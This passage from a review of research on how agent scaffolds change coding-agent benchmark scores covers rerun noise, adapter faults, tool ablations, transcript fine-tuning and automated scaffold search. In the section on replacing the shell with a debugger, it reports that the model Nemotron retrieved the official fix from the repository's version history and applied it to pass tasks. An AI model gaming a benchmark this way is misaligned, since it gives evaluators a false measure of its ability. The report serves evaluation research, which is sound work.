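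They then retested 73 tasks on which an OpenCode attempt had ended at the limit. Quadrupling the limit raised the number of successes from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts (p = 0.076). In a related test, adding Claude Code's prompt to continue raised the success rate from 59% to 63%. Neither gain was significant, but the model seldom reached the limit again on the same tasks, so the changes had few chances to help. If overlong replies occur largely at random, a new run will reach the limit on different tasks, and retesting the old ones will understate how many successes are lost to the limit.

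With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. OpenCode's lead of 14 percentage points (90% interval 7 to 23) was the largest of 21 differences on the hard tasks (three pairs of scaffolds for each of seven models), so it is probably inflated by chance. The lead was under 2 points on the other 445 tasks and about 3 points across all 490.

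Still, picking extreme cases does not fully explain the reversal. On the 445 tasks, OpenCode's performance relative to each of the other scaffolds varied between models by more than chance would explain (p = 0.002 and p < 0.001). This is an interaction between model and scaffold, which averaging over models can hide.

Averaging over tasks can also hide a scaffold effect. *Harness or Model?* compared developers' own scaffolds with a neutral one on 80 private tasks, using Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Neither model showed a detectable average difference. But for Opus 4.8, the scaffold that did better on one kind of task did worse on another. The two effects differed by 32.7 points, with a 95% interval of 9.7 to 56.7, so the size of the reversal is very uncertain.

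### Studies that found much larger gaps

Other studies report much larger gaps than those between Liu and Han's scaffolds. *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) tested three small coding models in six scaffolds and found that the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 to 44 points, depending on the model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found a gap of up to 28 points in a preregistered study, meaning that its hypotheses and analysis plan were published before data collection. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) raised one scaffold's score from 19.3% to 71.2% without changing the model or the scaffold's own loop.

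Small samples can explain some large gaps between scaffolds. In the 15-task tau-bench experiment from *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, the widest gap was for GPT-4o, which solved 10 tasks with one scaffold and 6 with another. Rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 with nothing changed raised its total from 11 to 13, a difference half as large. There is some evidence of a real scaffold effect, since the same scaffold came last for all three models. If the four scaffolds were equally good, that would happen about one time in 16.

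In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran each of two models once in each of three scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger relative of Terminal-Bench. Scores differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, and even the 8-point difference had a 95% interval that reached zero.

Liu and Han quote another comparison from Agents' Last Exam. Scores spanned 4.9 points across five scaffolds running the same model, and 16.8 points across twelve models in the same scaffold. The two spans aren't directly comparable, because a range tends to widen as more scores are added. Dividing each span by the range expected for that many scores from a standard normal distribution gives standard deviations of about 2.1 points for scaffolds and 5.2 for models. By this measure, models vary about two and a half times as much as scaffolds. The scaffold figure also includes chance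 variation between runs, because most of the configurations ran only once.

Zhao and colleagues also made only one attempt per task, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Even if their small models were very erratic, with a flip rate of 30%, a single run would have a standard deviation of 3.9 points. The scores of six equally good scaffolds would then span about 10 points by chance, far less than 28 or 44. Starace made three attempts at each question, and the 28-point gap has a 95% interval from 21 to 36, so chance does not explain that gap either.

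### Faulty connections

The jump that Zheng and colleagues measured came from changing the adapter, the code that connects a scaffold to the benchmark. They ran the model GLM 5.1 on 350 repair tasks with OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold for personal assistants. A general assistant doesn't by default submit its work in the form SWE-bench's grader requires. With a minimal adapter, the grader couldn't apply 69.1% of the submitted repairs to the code. The full adapter ignores the agent's closing message and collects the changes directly from the edited files, which cut that failure rate below 1.5%.

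About 62% of the repairs that the grader could apply with the minimal adapter passed, not far below the full adapter's 71.2%. Most of the 52-point jump therefore reflects whether finished work reached the grader rather than how well the agent repaired code. The figures average three runs, so chance explains almost none of the jump.

A different kind of fault affected Starace's study. Midway through the tests, Anthropic's service began returning an error code that Anthropic's own software library couldn't read. It ended or disrupted 314 attempts, all by Claude models and all in two of the three scaffolds. The study's largest gap depends on how one counts those attempts.

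The gap is between two scaffolds running Claude Opus 4.7 on GAIA's Level 2 questions. The lower-scoring one solved 144 of 258 attempts, or 56%, and lost none to the fault. The higher-scoring one solved 180 and lost 43 to it.

| Treatment of the 43 lost attempts | Higher-scoring scaffold | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Count them all as failures | 70% | 14 points |
| Leave them out | 84% | 28 points |
| Count them all as successes | 86% | 31 points |

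Starace reports the first two of these and prefers to leave out the lost attempts. Leaving them out is right if they would have succeeded as often as the others. But the fault occurred when the software had removed earlier web addresses from the conversation to save space, which happens in long attempts. Long attempts may involve harder questions, and if so, the true gap is below 28 points.

### Different tools under the name of a scaffold

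The scaffolds in that comparison also had different tools. Starace's baseline was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In the first alternative, Planner-Actor-Rater, the model plans, acts and reviews its answer in three separate roles. In the second, planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without any tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt. The study plan specified the same tools for all three scaffolds, but ReAct operated a web browser page by page, while the other two could send queries to a search tool, usually the model provider's own. The other two also had a text editor, which ReAct lacked.

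The table gives success rates on Level 2, leaving out the attempts affected by the software fault.

| Model | ReAct (browser) | Planner-Actor-Rater (search) | Planner-then-executor (search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

Only the two right-hand columns compare different structures with the same tools. For Opus, the 28-point gap shrinks to 1 point. Haiku still has a 26-point gap, and Gemini has an 11-point gap in the opposite direction. The differences for Sonnet and GPT-5.5 are small enough to be due to chance.

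This changes one of the study's main conclusions. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, and rejected the prediction because Opus showed the largest gap at Level 2. When the scaffolds have the same tools, Opus shows the smallest gap of the five models and Haiku, the weakest, shows the largest. Gemini's result still doesn't fit a simple rule based on model strength. The comparison also doesn't show whether Opus's gain over ReAct came from the search tool, the separate roles or both. A buyer choosing among these three scaffolds without modifying them would get the gain whatever its source.

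### Loops and fixed pipelines

Zhao and colleagues included two scaffolds, Agentless and AutoCodeRover, that give the model less control than the rest. The others run a loop in which the model chooses each action after seeing the result of the previous one. Agentless follows a fixed pipeline in which the model answers a set series of questions about where the bug is and how to repair it. It typically calls the model four times per task. AutoCodeRover is between a loop and a fixed pipeline, because the model directs the search for the bug but the scaffold controls when to move on to the repair.

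| Scaffold | Qwen3-Coder-Next | GLM-4.7-Flash | Devstral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode (loop) | 61 | 51 | 44 |
| OpenHands (loop) | 63 | 42 | 54 |
| mini-SWE-agent (loop) | 57 | 49 | 22 |
| SWE-agent (loop) | 22 | 51 | 31 |
| AutoCodeRover (phases) | 19 | 28 | 27 |
| Agentless (pipeline) | 39 | 23 | 17 |
| Gap across all six | 44 | 28 | 37 |
| Gap across the four loops | 41 | 9 | 32 |

Each entry is the number of tasks solved out of 100. Leaving out AutoCodeRover and Agentless removes most of the gap with GLM-4.7-Flash but little of it with the other two models. The comparison is unfair to both designs because Zhao and colleagues ran reduced versions of them. Agentless produced only one candidate repair and skipped its own tests, and AutoCodeRover ran without its regression-test phase.

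The variation in the table's 18 scores can be divided as in the invented example with models A and B. The scaffold's average effect accounts for 56%, the model's for 10%, and the particular pairing, together with chance, for 34%. Among the four loops alone, the share for pairing and chance rises to 51%, with 31% for the scaffold and 18% for the model. Which loop is best therefore depends heavily on the model, at least for small models under these conditions.

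A fixed procedure can also hurt by withholding information the model needs. *Safety Under Scaffolding* compared scaffolds on safety tests, many of them multiple-choice. Loops and multi-agent scaffolds lowered the average score by less than a point. A scaffold that split each question into parts, and left the answer options out of some parts, lowered it by 7.3 points.

A scaffold that performs most of a task can also hide differences between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* includes a test in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The original scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the data, and the submissions were identical for all seven models tested this way. When the researchers left those steps to the models, accuracy ranged from zero for Llama-3.3-70B to perfect for four of the others.

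### Limits on length and time

Limits explain part of the gap that remains among the loops. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved only 22 tasks in SWE-agent, against 57 to 63 in the other three loops. Zhao and colleagues classified the cause of each failure, using two language models as reviewers. In SWE-agent, 95% of this model's failures ended in repeated, fruitless actions or an exhausted budget, compared with 32% in OpenHands. The scaffold wasn't simply broken, because GLM-4.7-Flash solved 51 tasks in SWE-agent, its joint-best result, and 35% of its failures there ended in the same ways.

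The scaffolds had different limits on steps and time, and Zhao and colleagues tightened some of these limits during the study to stop very long attempts. They acknowledge that this may have influenced the results. They also cite the model's developers, who report success rates between 70.6% and 71.3% in three scaffolds, so changing the scaffold doesn't inevitably lower the model's success rate by 40 points.

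A calculation by Liu and Han shows how an output limit can create a gap between scaffolds' scores. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. Liu and Han then recounted every attempt that had produced more than about 7,900 tokens of output as a failure. Claude Code's score fell to 53.5%, OpenCode's to 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent's to 33.7%. Scaffolds that typically used more output scored lower, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores was about 20 points. If the model had been given the limit in its instructions, it might have produced less output, so a real test could show a smaller gap.

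A time limit doesn't always matter, however. OpenCode had less time than Claude Code for the hard tasks with Qwen3.8-27B, and 12 of its attempts over two runs ran out of time. With the longer limit, none did, but successes rose only from 31 to 32 out of 89, so most of the attempts that had run out of time would have failed anyway.

### Weaker models and specialized training

Real differences between loops remain even with a sound connection and matched outer limits. Zheng and colleagues gave every scaffold the same task text, a one-hour limit and, where the software allowed it, a 300-turn limit. With GLM 5.1, the scores of seven scaffolds ranged from 62.9% for GenericAgent to 73.1% for Hermes Agent. With the weaker model Qwen 3.6-flash, GenericAgent scored 38.5% and Hermes Agent 62.8%, a gap of 24 points. These scores are averages over repeated runs on 350 tasks, so rerun noise is unlikely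 to explain the differences.

This result and Haiku's 26-point gap both suggest that weaker models depend more on their scaffold, but part of the pattern arises because scores can't exceed 100%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 93% and 95% in all three of Liu and Han's scaffolds, which leaves little room for a gap in percentage points. In log-odds, its 2-point lead with Claude Code is equivalent to about 7 points for a model that solves 75% of the tasks, so a small gap near the top of the scale doesn't prove that the scaffold no longer matters.

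In several cases, a model's strength is also a poor predictor of how much its score changes with the scaffold. Qwen3.8-27B outscored Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, but its score fell more in OpenCode. In the rerun experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 was the strongest model and had the largest gap between scaffolds.

Training for a particular scaffold may matter more. Devstral-Small, which its developers built with the team behind OpenHands, solved 54 tasks in OpenHands but only 22 in mini-SWE-agent. Liu and Han cite a finding that models trained on records from one scaffold lose as much as 29 points in another, while base models without that training vary far less. But training in a scaffold evidently doesn't always make a model depend on it. DeepSWE-preview trained in R2E-Gym and scored only 3 points higher there than in nano-agent, while the general model it was built from scored more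 than 7 points higher.

These experiments support the claim that replacing one mature scaffold with another usually moves a capable model's score by a few points, provided that its work reaches the grader and it rarely runs into the limits set for the run. The gap can be much larger for some weaker or specialized models, and for any model whose scaffold withholds a tool it needs, cuts it off or fails to deliver its work. The results therefore don't support a general claim that the scaffold hardly matters, or that it matters as much as the model. Whether to count a scaffold's failures as scaffold effects depends on the question being asked. For example, OpenCode's handling of long replies would affect a buyer's own work, but a faulty benchmark adapter would not.

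### Six scaffolds or six attempts

Zhao and colleagues also counted the tasks that each model solved in at least one of the six scaffolds. This total, the union, was well above the model's best score in a single scaffold.

| Model | Best single scaffold | Solved in at least one of six | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 63 | 79 | 16 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 51 | 62 | 11 |
| Devstral-Small | 54 | 64 | 10 |

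The union could exceed the best single score because it counts six attempts at each task instead of one, even if the scaffolds don't bring out different abilities. Suppose that Qwen3-Coder-Next in OpenHands always solved 48 of the tasks, had a 50% chance on each of another 30 and never solved the remaining 22. It would average 63 tasks per run, with a flip rate of 15%. The chance of failing one of the uncertain tasks six times in a row is 1/64, so six runs in OpenHands alone would solve 48 + 30 × 63/64, or about 77.5 tasks on average, which is close to the union of 79.

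Those success rates are invented, but repeated attempts have produced gains of the same size in real evaluations. DeepSWE-preview's success rate rose from 34.4% with one attempt to 52.9% with five, all in R2E-Gym. That 18.5-point gain from repetition alone is larger than any of the three differences in the table.

The fair comparison is between the union and the best scaffold's pass@6, just as pass_X@2 should be compared with two attempts by the better agent. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't make this comparison, because they kept only one attempt per combination. The six scaffolds may well complement each other, but showing this for Qwen3-Coder-Next would require five more runs in OpenHands.

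### Token costs

Scaffolds that solve about the same number of tasks can use very different amounts of text. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, Liu and Han found that Claude Code cost three to four times as much per attempt as OpenCode. Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

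Token use depends on the length of the instructions and tool descriptions sent with every call, how much history the scaffold keeps, and the number of calls. The fixed text comes to about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent still used the most tokens of the three, because it needed 141 calls per attempt, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and each call sends the growing history again.

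Vats and Golev report a much larger difference, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as a scaffold called Goose. That ratio is unreliable because the two scaffolds report their usage differently and Goose's figures look implausibly low. They work out to between 550 and 750 tokens per turn, less than the fixed text that even mini-SWE-agent sends with each call. Goose's counter therefore probably omits most of the text that Goose sends repeatedly. OpenCode may still use more tokens per solved task.

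Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by counting tokens on the server that ran the models. Qwen3-Coder-Next used 9.5 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 87.8 million in SWE-agent. These figures include tokens spent on failed attempts, so SWE-agent's long failures both raised its token count per solved task and lowered its score.

A scaffold that scores higher can also cost more to run. Zheng and colleagues tested GLM 5.1 on 350 tasks with two scaffolds. Hermes Agent solved 73.1% for $389, and GenericAgent solved 62.9% for $86. GenericAgent could therefore make four attempts at each task for the price of one with Hermes Agent. The extra attempts might more than close the 10-point gap, but only if the user could reliably tell which of the four repairs was correct.

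## Experiments that change one part of the scaffold

GenericAgent and Hermes Agent differ in many ways, so the 10-point gap between them doesn't show which difference matters. In an ablation, the experimenter removes or changes one part of a scaffold, keeps the model, the tasks and the rest of the scaffold the same, and attributes the change in score to that part.

The measured effect of adding a component depends on what else is in the scaffold. In a hypothetical example, an experimenter can add a to-do list, a syntax checker or both to a bare scaffold.

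| Parts present | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Neither | 60% |
| To-do list | 65% |
| Syntax checker | 65% |
| Both | 66% |

Each part adds 5 points if it is added first and 1 point if it is added last. This happens when two parts mostly fix the same failed attempts. Someone who tests each part on the bare scaffold would expect the pair to add 10 points. Someone who removes one part at a time from the full scaffold would find that neither matters much and might drop both, lowering the score by 6 points. Averaging over the two orders gives each part 3 points, which sums to the full 6. But a developer deciding whether to keep the checker in the full scaffold needs the 1-point figure.

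Parts can also need each other. A tool for retrieving deleted text is useless unless another part deletes text.

Measuring the overlap between two parts requires scores for four versions of the scaffold, with both parts, each part alone, and neither. Here the overlap is 66 − 65 − 65 + 60 = −4 points. If each score has rerun noise of 1.5 points, this estimate has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √4 = 3 points, so one run of each version couldn't reliably detect the overlap. Testing every combination of ten optional parts would require 1,024 versions. Most studies therefore test each part with the rest of the scaffold fixed in a single version.

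### Making room in the context window

In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a scaffold with interchangeable parts and tested it with three sizes of the model Nemotron-3 and with Mistral-Medium-3.5. They compared ways of handling a conversation that outgrows the context window. Elision replaces old tool results with short stubs, and summarization has the model condense its older history. Without either method, the attempt ends when the window is full. The table shows the four models' average scores on SWE-bench Verified with a 32,000-token window.

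| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Elision | 45% |
| Summarization | 46% |
| Elision, summarization and a tool for recalling the elided text | 46% |

Elision alone adds 35 points and summarization alone adds 36, but combining both with the recall tool also adds only 36. Either method stops the context window from overflowing, so adding the other helps very little. The recall tool made no difference to accuracy, and most models almost never used it.

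The benefit also shrinks as the window grows. Averaged over the methods, it fell from 35.7 points at 32,000 tokens to 15.9 at 64,000, 5.5 at 96,000 and 2.7 at 128,000. Over the same range, the share of unmanaged attempts that overflowed fell from 79% to 9%.

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, found the same pattern with a different scaffold and the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. One version of the scaffold kept the whole conversation and stopped when it no longer fit in the context window. The other began shortening older tool results when the window was half full. Both versions made one attempt at each of 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

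| Window in tokens | Solved with full history | Solved with shortened history | Solved only with full history | Solved only with shortened history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 | 5 | 34 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 | 9 | 20 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 | 10 | 9 |

In the tightest window, the split of 34 to 5 is far beyond what chance would produce. The evidence is weaker in the middle window (p = 0.06). In the widest, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −5.9 to 4.7 percentage points, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible. Results were similar on a second benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the count rose from 31 to 72 of 316 tasks in a tight window and went from 101 to 99 in the widest.

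Without retuning, the same changes also helped three other models in the tightest window. Devstral went from 22 solved tasks to 53, Qwen3.8 from 32 to 54, and Nemotron from 16 to 25, although Nemotron's gain was not quite significant.

But Lewis changed more than one part of the scaffold. The second version also warned the model when it repeated a failing command, and it corrected a few predictable command errors. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, but Fan and colleagues got large gains from context management alone, so the shortened history is probably the main cause. It helped largely by letting attempts continue for longer. With the smallest context window, the second version made about twice as many model calls and ran for over three times as long in total.

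A laboratory that tests with a small context window could therefore conclude that context management is one of the most valuable parts of a scaffold, while another with a large window could conclude that it adds nothing, and both would be right about their own setup.

### Replacing tools

Magnuson and colleagues replaced the shell (the command line) with pdb, a debugger that pauses a Python program so the user can inspect its variables. Both versions of the scaffold had the same prompts, limits, and tools for searching, editing and testing code. The researchers ran each version three times on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks with two models, and later added a version with both the shell and pdb.

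| | Nemotron-3-Ultra | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, shell | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| One attempt, debugger | 49.6% | 40.3% |
| One attempt, both tools available | 58.1% | 57.9% |
| At least one success in two shell attempts | 62.7% | 64.7% |
| At least one success in two debugger attempts | 55.9% | 47.8% |
| At least one success in one attempt with each tool | 60.3% | 60.0% |

In an earlier pilot study with one run per version, every version solved a few tasks that no other did. The repeated runs showed that this was mostly chance, rather than a sign that the tools suited different bugs, as the pilot had suggested. One attempt with each tool scored lower than two attempts with the shell, by 2.4 points for Nemotron and 4.7 for GPT-OSS.

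The debugger agent's low score comes mainly from removing the shell. Adding the shell back alongside the debugger raised the score by 8.5 points for Nemotron and 17.6 for GPT-OSS. Adding the debugger to the shell raised it by only a little over 1 point, which could be chance. The debugger-only version also blocked edits until the model had successfully used the debugger, while the combined version didn't, and this difference may also have affected the scores.

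In the pilot, the debugger version solved 57.0% of tasks with Nemotron and 52.2% with GPT-OSS, 7 and 12 points more than in the main study. Chance can't explain these differences, because the standard deviations between runs were only 1.4 and 0.8 points. The shell version's scores moved by less than 2 points between the studies, so something in the debugger version or its setup probably changed. If so, how much replacing the shell lowers scores depends heavily on how the experimenter builds the replacement.

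A shell can also raise a score by letting the model cheat. In an early run, Nemotron used the shell to find the official fix in the project's version history, then applied that fix. The researchers removed the history before the main study. Otherwise, taking away the shell would have lowered the score partly because the model could no longer cheat this way.

In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) removed tools from coding agents but left them able to run commands. They tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5, three times each, on 93 computation tasks and 100 SWE-bench tasks. The agents had their normal tools, a shell with read-only browsing tools, or a single tool that runs Python and shell code. The table compares the single tool with the cheaper of the other two sets.

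| Tasks | Agent | Change in pass rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | 0.0 points | −24.6% |
| Computation | Codex | +2.5 | −6.7% (not significant) |
| Code repair | Claude Code | −1.7 | +14.4% (not significant) |
| Code repair | Codex | +0.3 | −19.9% |

None of the changes in pass rate was significant, but the study could easily have missed a small effect. If outcomes flip on about 10% of tasks between runs, the difference between two three-run averages on 100 tasks has a margin of error of about 3.6 points.

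The savings depended on how each agent used the tool. Codex tended to combine several searches in one script and limit how much text came back, which cut its input tokens on code repair by a quarter. Claude Code produced 40% more output tokens on the same tasks, partly because it had to write a script for every edit. Codex's restriction was also weaker, since only an instruction in the prompt told it not to use its built-in editing tool, though it rarely used that tool.

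These results fit the debugger study. Every agent in Yang, Yu and Desell's experiment could still run arbitrary code, and their pass rates barely changed, while the debugger-only agents had no general shell and lost 7 to 16 points. The results also suggest that specialized tools matter less than they did in 2024, when SWE-agent's file tools added 10.7 points over a plain shell.

### The same part with different models

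Which tools work best depends on the model. In one test, Fan and colleagues removed the planning tool, which lets the model keep a written plan. In another, they removed the file and search tools, which left the shell as the model's only general tool. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved with a 128,000-token context window.

| Model | Full scaffold | No planning tool | Shell only |
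|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2 | 13.6 | 10.2 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6 | 69.0 | 45.4 |

Removing the file tools lowered scores by 9 points on average, but none of the four models changed by close to that amount. The smallest Nemotron fell 15 points and Mistral fell 23, while the largest Nemotron gained 3.6. These three changes were significant, as was the smallest model's drop without the planning tool. The interaction between model and scaffold can be traced here to a single part, the file tools.

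The records of the attempts help explain these results. The smallest model ended 69% of its attempts without editing any code when it had no planning tool, compared with 28% when it had one. The two strongest models did about as well with or without the tool, but with it they made fewer redundant checks and cost about 30% less. When the smallest model had only a shell, it often called file tools that no longer existed, and 66% of its shell-only attempts on Terminal-Bench ended with such a call.

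Mistral had the highest score with the full scaffold but lost the most without the file tools, so a model's overall strength doesn't predict the effect of removing them. On Terminal-Bench, where most work happens on the command line, Mistral scored 6.7 points higher with the shell alone, but the difference wasn't significant.

Even this experiment removes more than one thing. The file tools automatically check the code after each edit and block changes to any file the model hasn't read, so removing the tools also removes those safeguards.

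### Training on one scaffold's transcripts

A model that calls missing tools has probably learned to expect them. Developers often fine-tune a model (train it further) on transcripts of successful attempts in one scaffold. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) tested how well the benefits carry over to other scaffolds. The table shows the SWE-bench Verified scores of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before and after the company Nebius fine-tuned it on transcripts from OpenHands. The OpenHands scores are published figures, and the researchers measured the others.

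| Scaffold | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 25.2% | 49.7% | 24.5 points |
| Claude Code | 26.8% | 46.0% | 19.2 |
| OpenCode | 27.6% | 35.8% | 8.2 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 14.0% | 20.4% | 6.4 |

This is the source of the 29-point loss that Liu and Han cite, from 49.7% in OpenHands to 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent. The original model already scored 11 points lower in mini-SWE-agent, so the training accounts for only the other 18 points, which are the part of its gain that didn't carry over.

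The fine-tuning added an average of 14.6 points across the four scaffolds, but a test in OpenHands alone would show a gain of 24.5. In the statistical model's terms, training raised both the model's general skill and its fit with OpenHands. On a leaderboard that uses only OpenHands, the whole 24.5-point gain would look like general skill.

Another model, SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B, scored 52.6% in OpenHands but only 8.4% in OpenCode, below its base model's 18.4% there. It had learned to write tool calls in a format that OpenCode couldn't read, so most of its attempts contained no usable action. Like a faulty benchmark adapter, a format mismatch can hide most of a model's ability, and a small software fix might restore the score.

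Thangarajah and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on 576 successful transcripts from Claude Code. Its score rose from 42.8% to 52.8% in Claude Code, from 35.4% to 39.2% in mini-SWE-agent and from 46.0% to 47.6% in OpenCode. They argue that the model learned a general planning skill, because it improved in scaffolds it wasn't trained on. But most of the gain didn't transfer to those scaffolds, and the 1.6-point rise in OpenCode could be chance. The training also changed the model's highest-scoring scaffold from OpenCode to Claude Code.

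*SKT* (2026) found that, in one case, about half of the benefit of training on transcripts carried over from one scaffold to another. A small Qwen model scored 4.94 in the DeepAgents scaffold before training, 9.29 after training on transcripts from the OpenCode scaffold, and 13.62 after training on DeepAgents transcripts.

The choice of test scaffold can determine whether training seems to have helped or hurt. In *CoTrace* (2026), a base model solved 34.7% of SWE-bench Lite tasks in mini-SWE-agent, while a version fine-tuned on transcripts solved 24.7%. The fine-tuned version solved 35.0% in a scaffold that the developers had adapted to it. The main change was that it finished without submitting a repair on 64 tasks, down from 155.

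Training in practice environments may carry over to a new scaffold better than fine-tuning on transcripts. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) tested two trained versions of a 30-billion-parameter model in an unfamiliar scaffold. The version fine-tuned on transcripts produced a valid submission in 17.7% of attempts, compared with 83.9% for the version trained in the paper's synthetic environments.

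When a test uses only one scaffold, some of the model's apparent skill is therefore skill with that scaffold. The evidence for large scaffold effects comes mostly from open models with 9 to 32 billion parameters. Liu and Han found little sign that Claude Opus 5.5 depends on Claude Code, so these effects may be much smaller for leading commercial models.

### Thirty-five releases of one scaffold

Scaffold developers often add or change parts several times a week. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether these changes improve the agent overall. They ran 35 successive releases of Alibaba's Qwen Code twice each on the same 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with a fixed copy of one Qwen model on their own server.

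Scores ranged from 23% to 39% and showed no significant trend over time (rank correlation 0.21, p = 0.23). Average token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones. The newer releases had longer instructions and tool descriptions and took more turns.

One release raised token use by 52% in a day without changing the success rate. It included rewritten search tools and a new way of presenting tool results to the model. All the project's automatic checks passed because they tested whether the software worked, not how well the agent solved tasks or how many tokens it used.

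Some releases probably were better than others, but much of the variation between releases is noise. The two runs of each release agreed on 87.7% of outcomes, which is weaker evidence of real changes between releases than the researchers conclude. With 50 tasks, disagreement on the other 12.3% gives the average of two runs a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If all 35 releases were equally good, the best and worst would still differ by about 10 points on average, compared with the observed gap of 16.

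The same noise makes the main result uncertain. A correlation of 0.21 from 35 releases is compatible with either no trend or a moderate improvement. The agents had only ten minutes per task, which may have penalized later releases for taking more turns. Later releases may also suit newer models better, which a test with one fixed model can't show. The evidence that token use rose is much stronger than the evidence that scores didn't improve.

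### Automatic search can reward luck

Some developers now use software to improve a scaffold. In each round, a language model proposes a change to the scaffold's instructions, tools or code, and a program tests the new version and keeps whichever version scores higher. If the scores are noisy, the program can accept harmful changes and reject useful ones.

Zeng and colleagues put rerun noise on Terminal-Bench at up to 4.5 points. With 4.5 points of noise, the difference between two single-run scores has a standard deviation of 4.5 × √2 = 6.4 points. A change that truly adds 1 point will then score higher than the old version only 56% of the time, and a change that lowers the true score by 1 point will score higher 44% of the time. Identifying the better version 90% of the time would take almost 70 runs of each.

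Their experiments with evolving instructions show how this accumulates. They ran two search methods eight times each on Terminal-Bench, then re-evaluated every accepted version with eight attempts per task. Scores appeared to rise by 6.9 to 9.0 points during the search, but on re-evaluation the changes ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2. Each round of the search had favored versions that scored well by luck.

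The searches failed even though some of the proposed instructions improved performance, because the programs couldn't identify which ones did. When Zeng and colleagues compared pairs of candidates using one attempt each, the candidate with the higher score was the better one 49.7% of the time. Having language models read the full record of an attempt didn't help either.

Published comparisons of search methods rarely allow for this noise. In nine papers that Zeng and colleagues surveyed, the proposed method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. Detecting a difference of that size reliably would take about five complete searches per method on a spreadsheet benchmark and 23 on Terminal-Bench. Of the 171 results in those papers, only six were averages over more than one search, and none included a measure of variation.

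Some published gains of 10 to 40 points are too large to be luck, but many come from flaws in the grading. For example, a grader might accept only one answer format, and the search for better instructions finds one that tells the model to use that format. Zeng and colleagues examined 27 combinations of model and benchmark with reported gains of more than 3 points. Adding one sentence to the original instructions recovered a median of 90% of the gain. After they fixed the grading, the median gain on the affected benchmarks fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

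A scaffold that improves on one set of tasks may do worse on another. *TransHarness* (2026) used Deep-SWE to test a version of mini-SWE-agent that an automatic method, Meta-Harness, had modified. The modified version scored 69.0%, compared with 73.2% for the original. Newly solved tasks added 12.7 points, but failures on tasks that the original had solved subtracted 16.8. The net loss is uncertain because single runs on Deep-SWE often vary by 2 or 3 points, and rerunning the original scaffold would also have produced some of the gains and losses. The comparison also comes from the developers of a rival method.

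## What leaderboard data show when analysed afterwards

Experiments that swap scaffolds or their parts seldom cover more than a few models and one or two benchmarks. Public leaderboards hold results for dozens of models, and several researchers have used them to estimate how much models and scaffolds matter in general. But the combinations of model and scaffold on a leaderboard were not chosen to separate the two effects.

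Most of these analyses draw on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by a research group at Princeton University. For the first HAL paper, Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at benchmark tasks. They tested nine models, some at two reasoning-effort settings, on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, scientific computing and customer service. The benchmarks include GAIA, the airline tasks of tau-bench, and SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified.

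Earlier results were of little use for comparing these models, because developers had tested them in different scaffolds or not at all. Kapoor and colleagues found that only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of the models in the same scaffold. HAL's software connects any scaffold to any of the benchmarks through one short Python function, gives each task its own isolated machine and records every call to the model. The grading then stays the same when the evaluator changes the scaffold.

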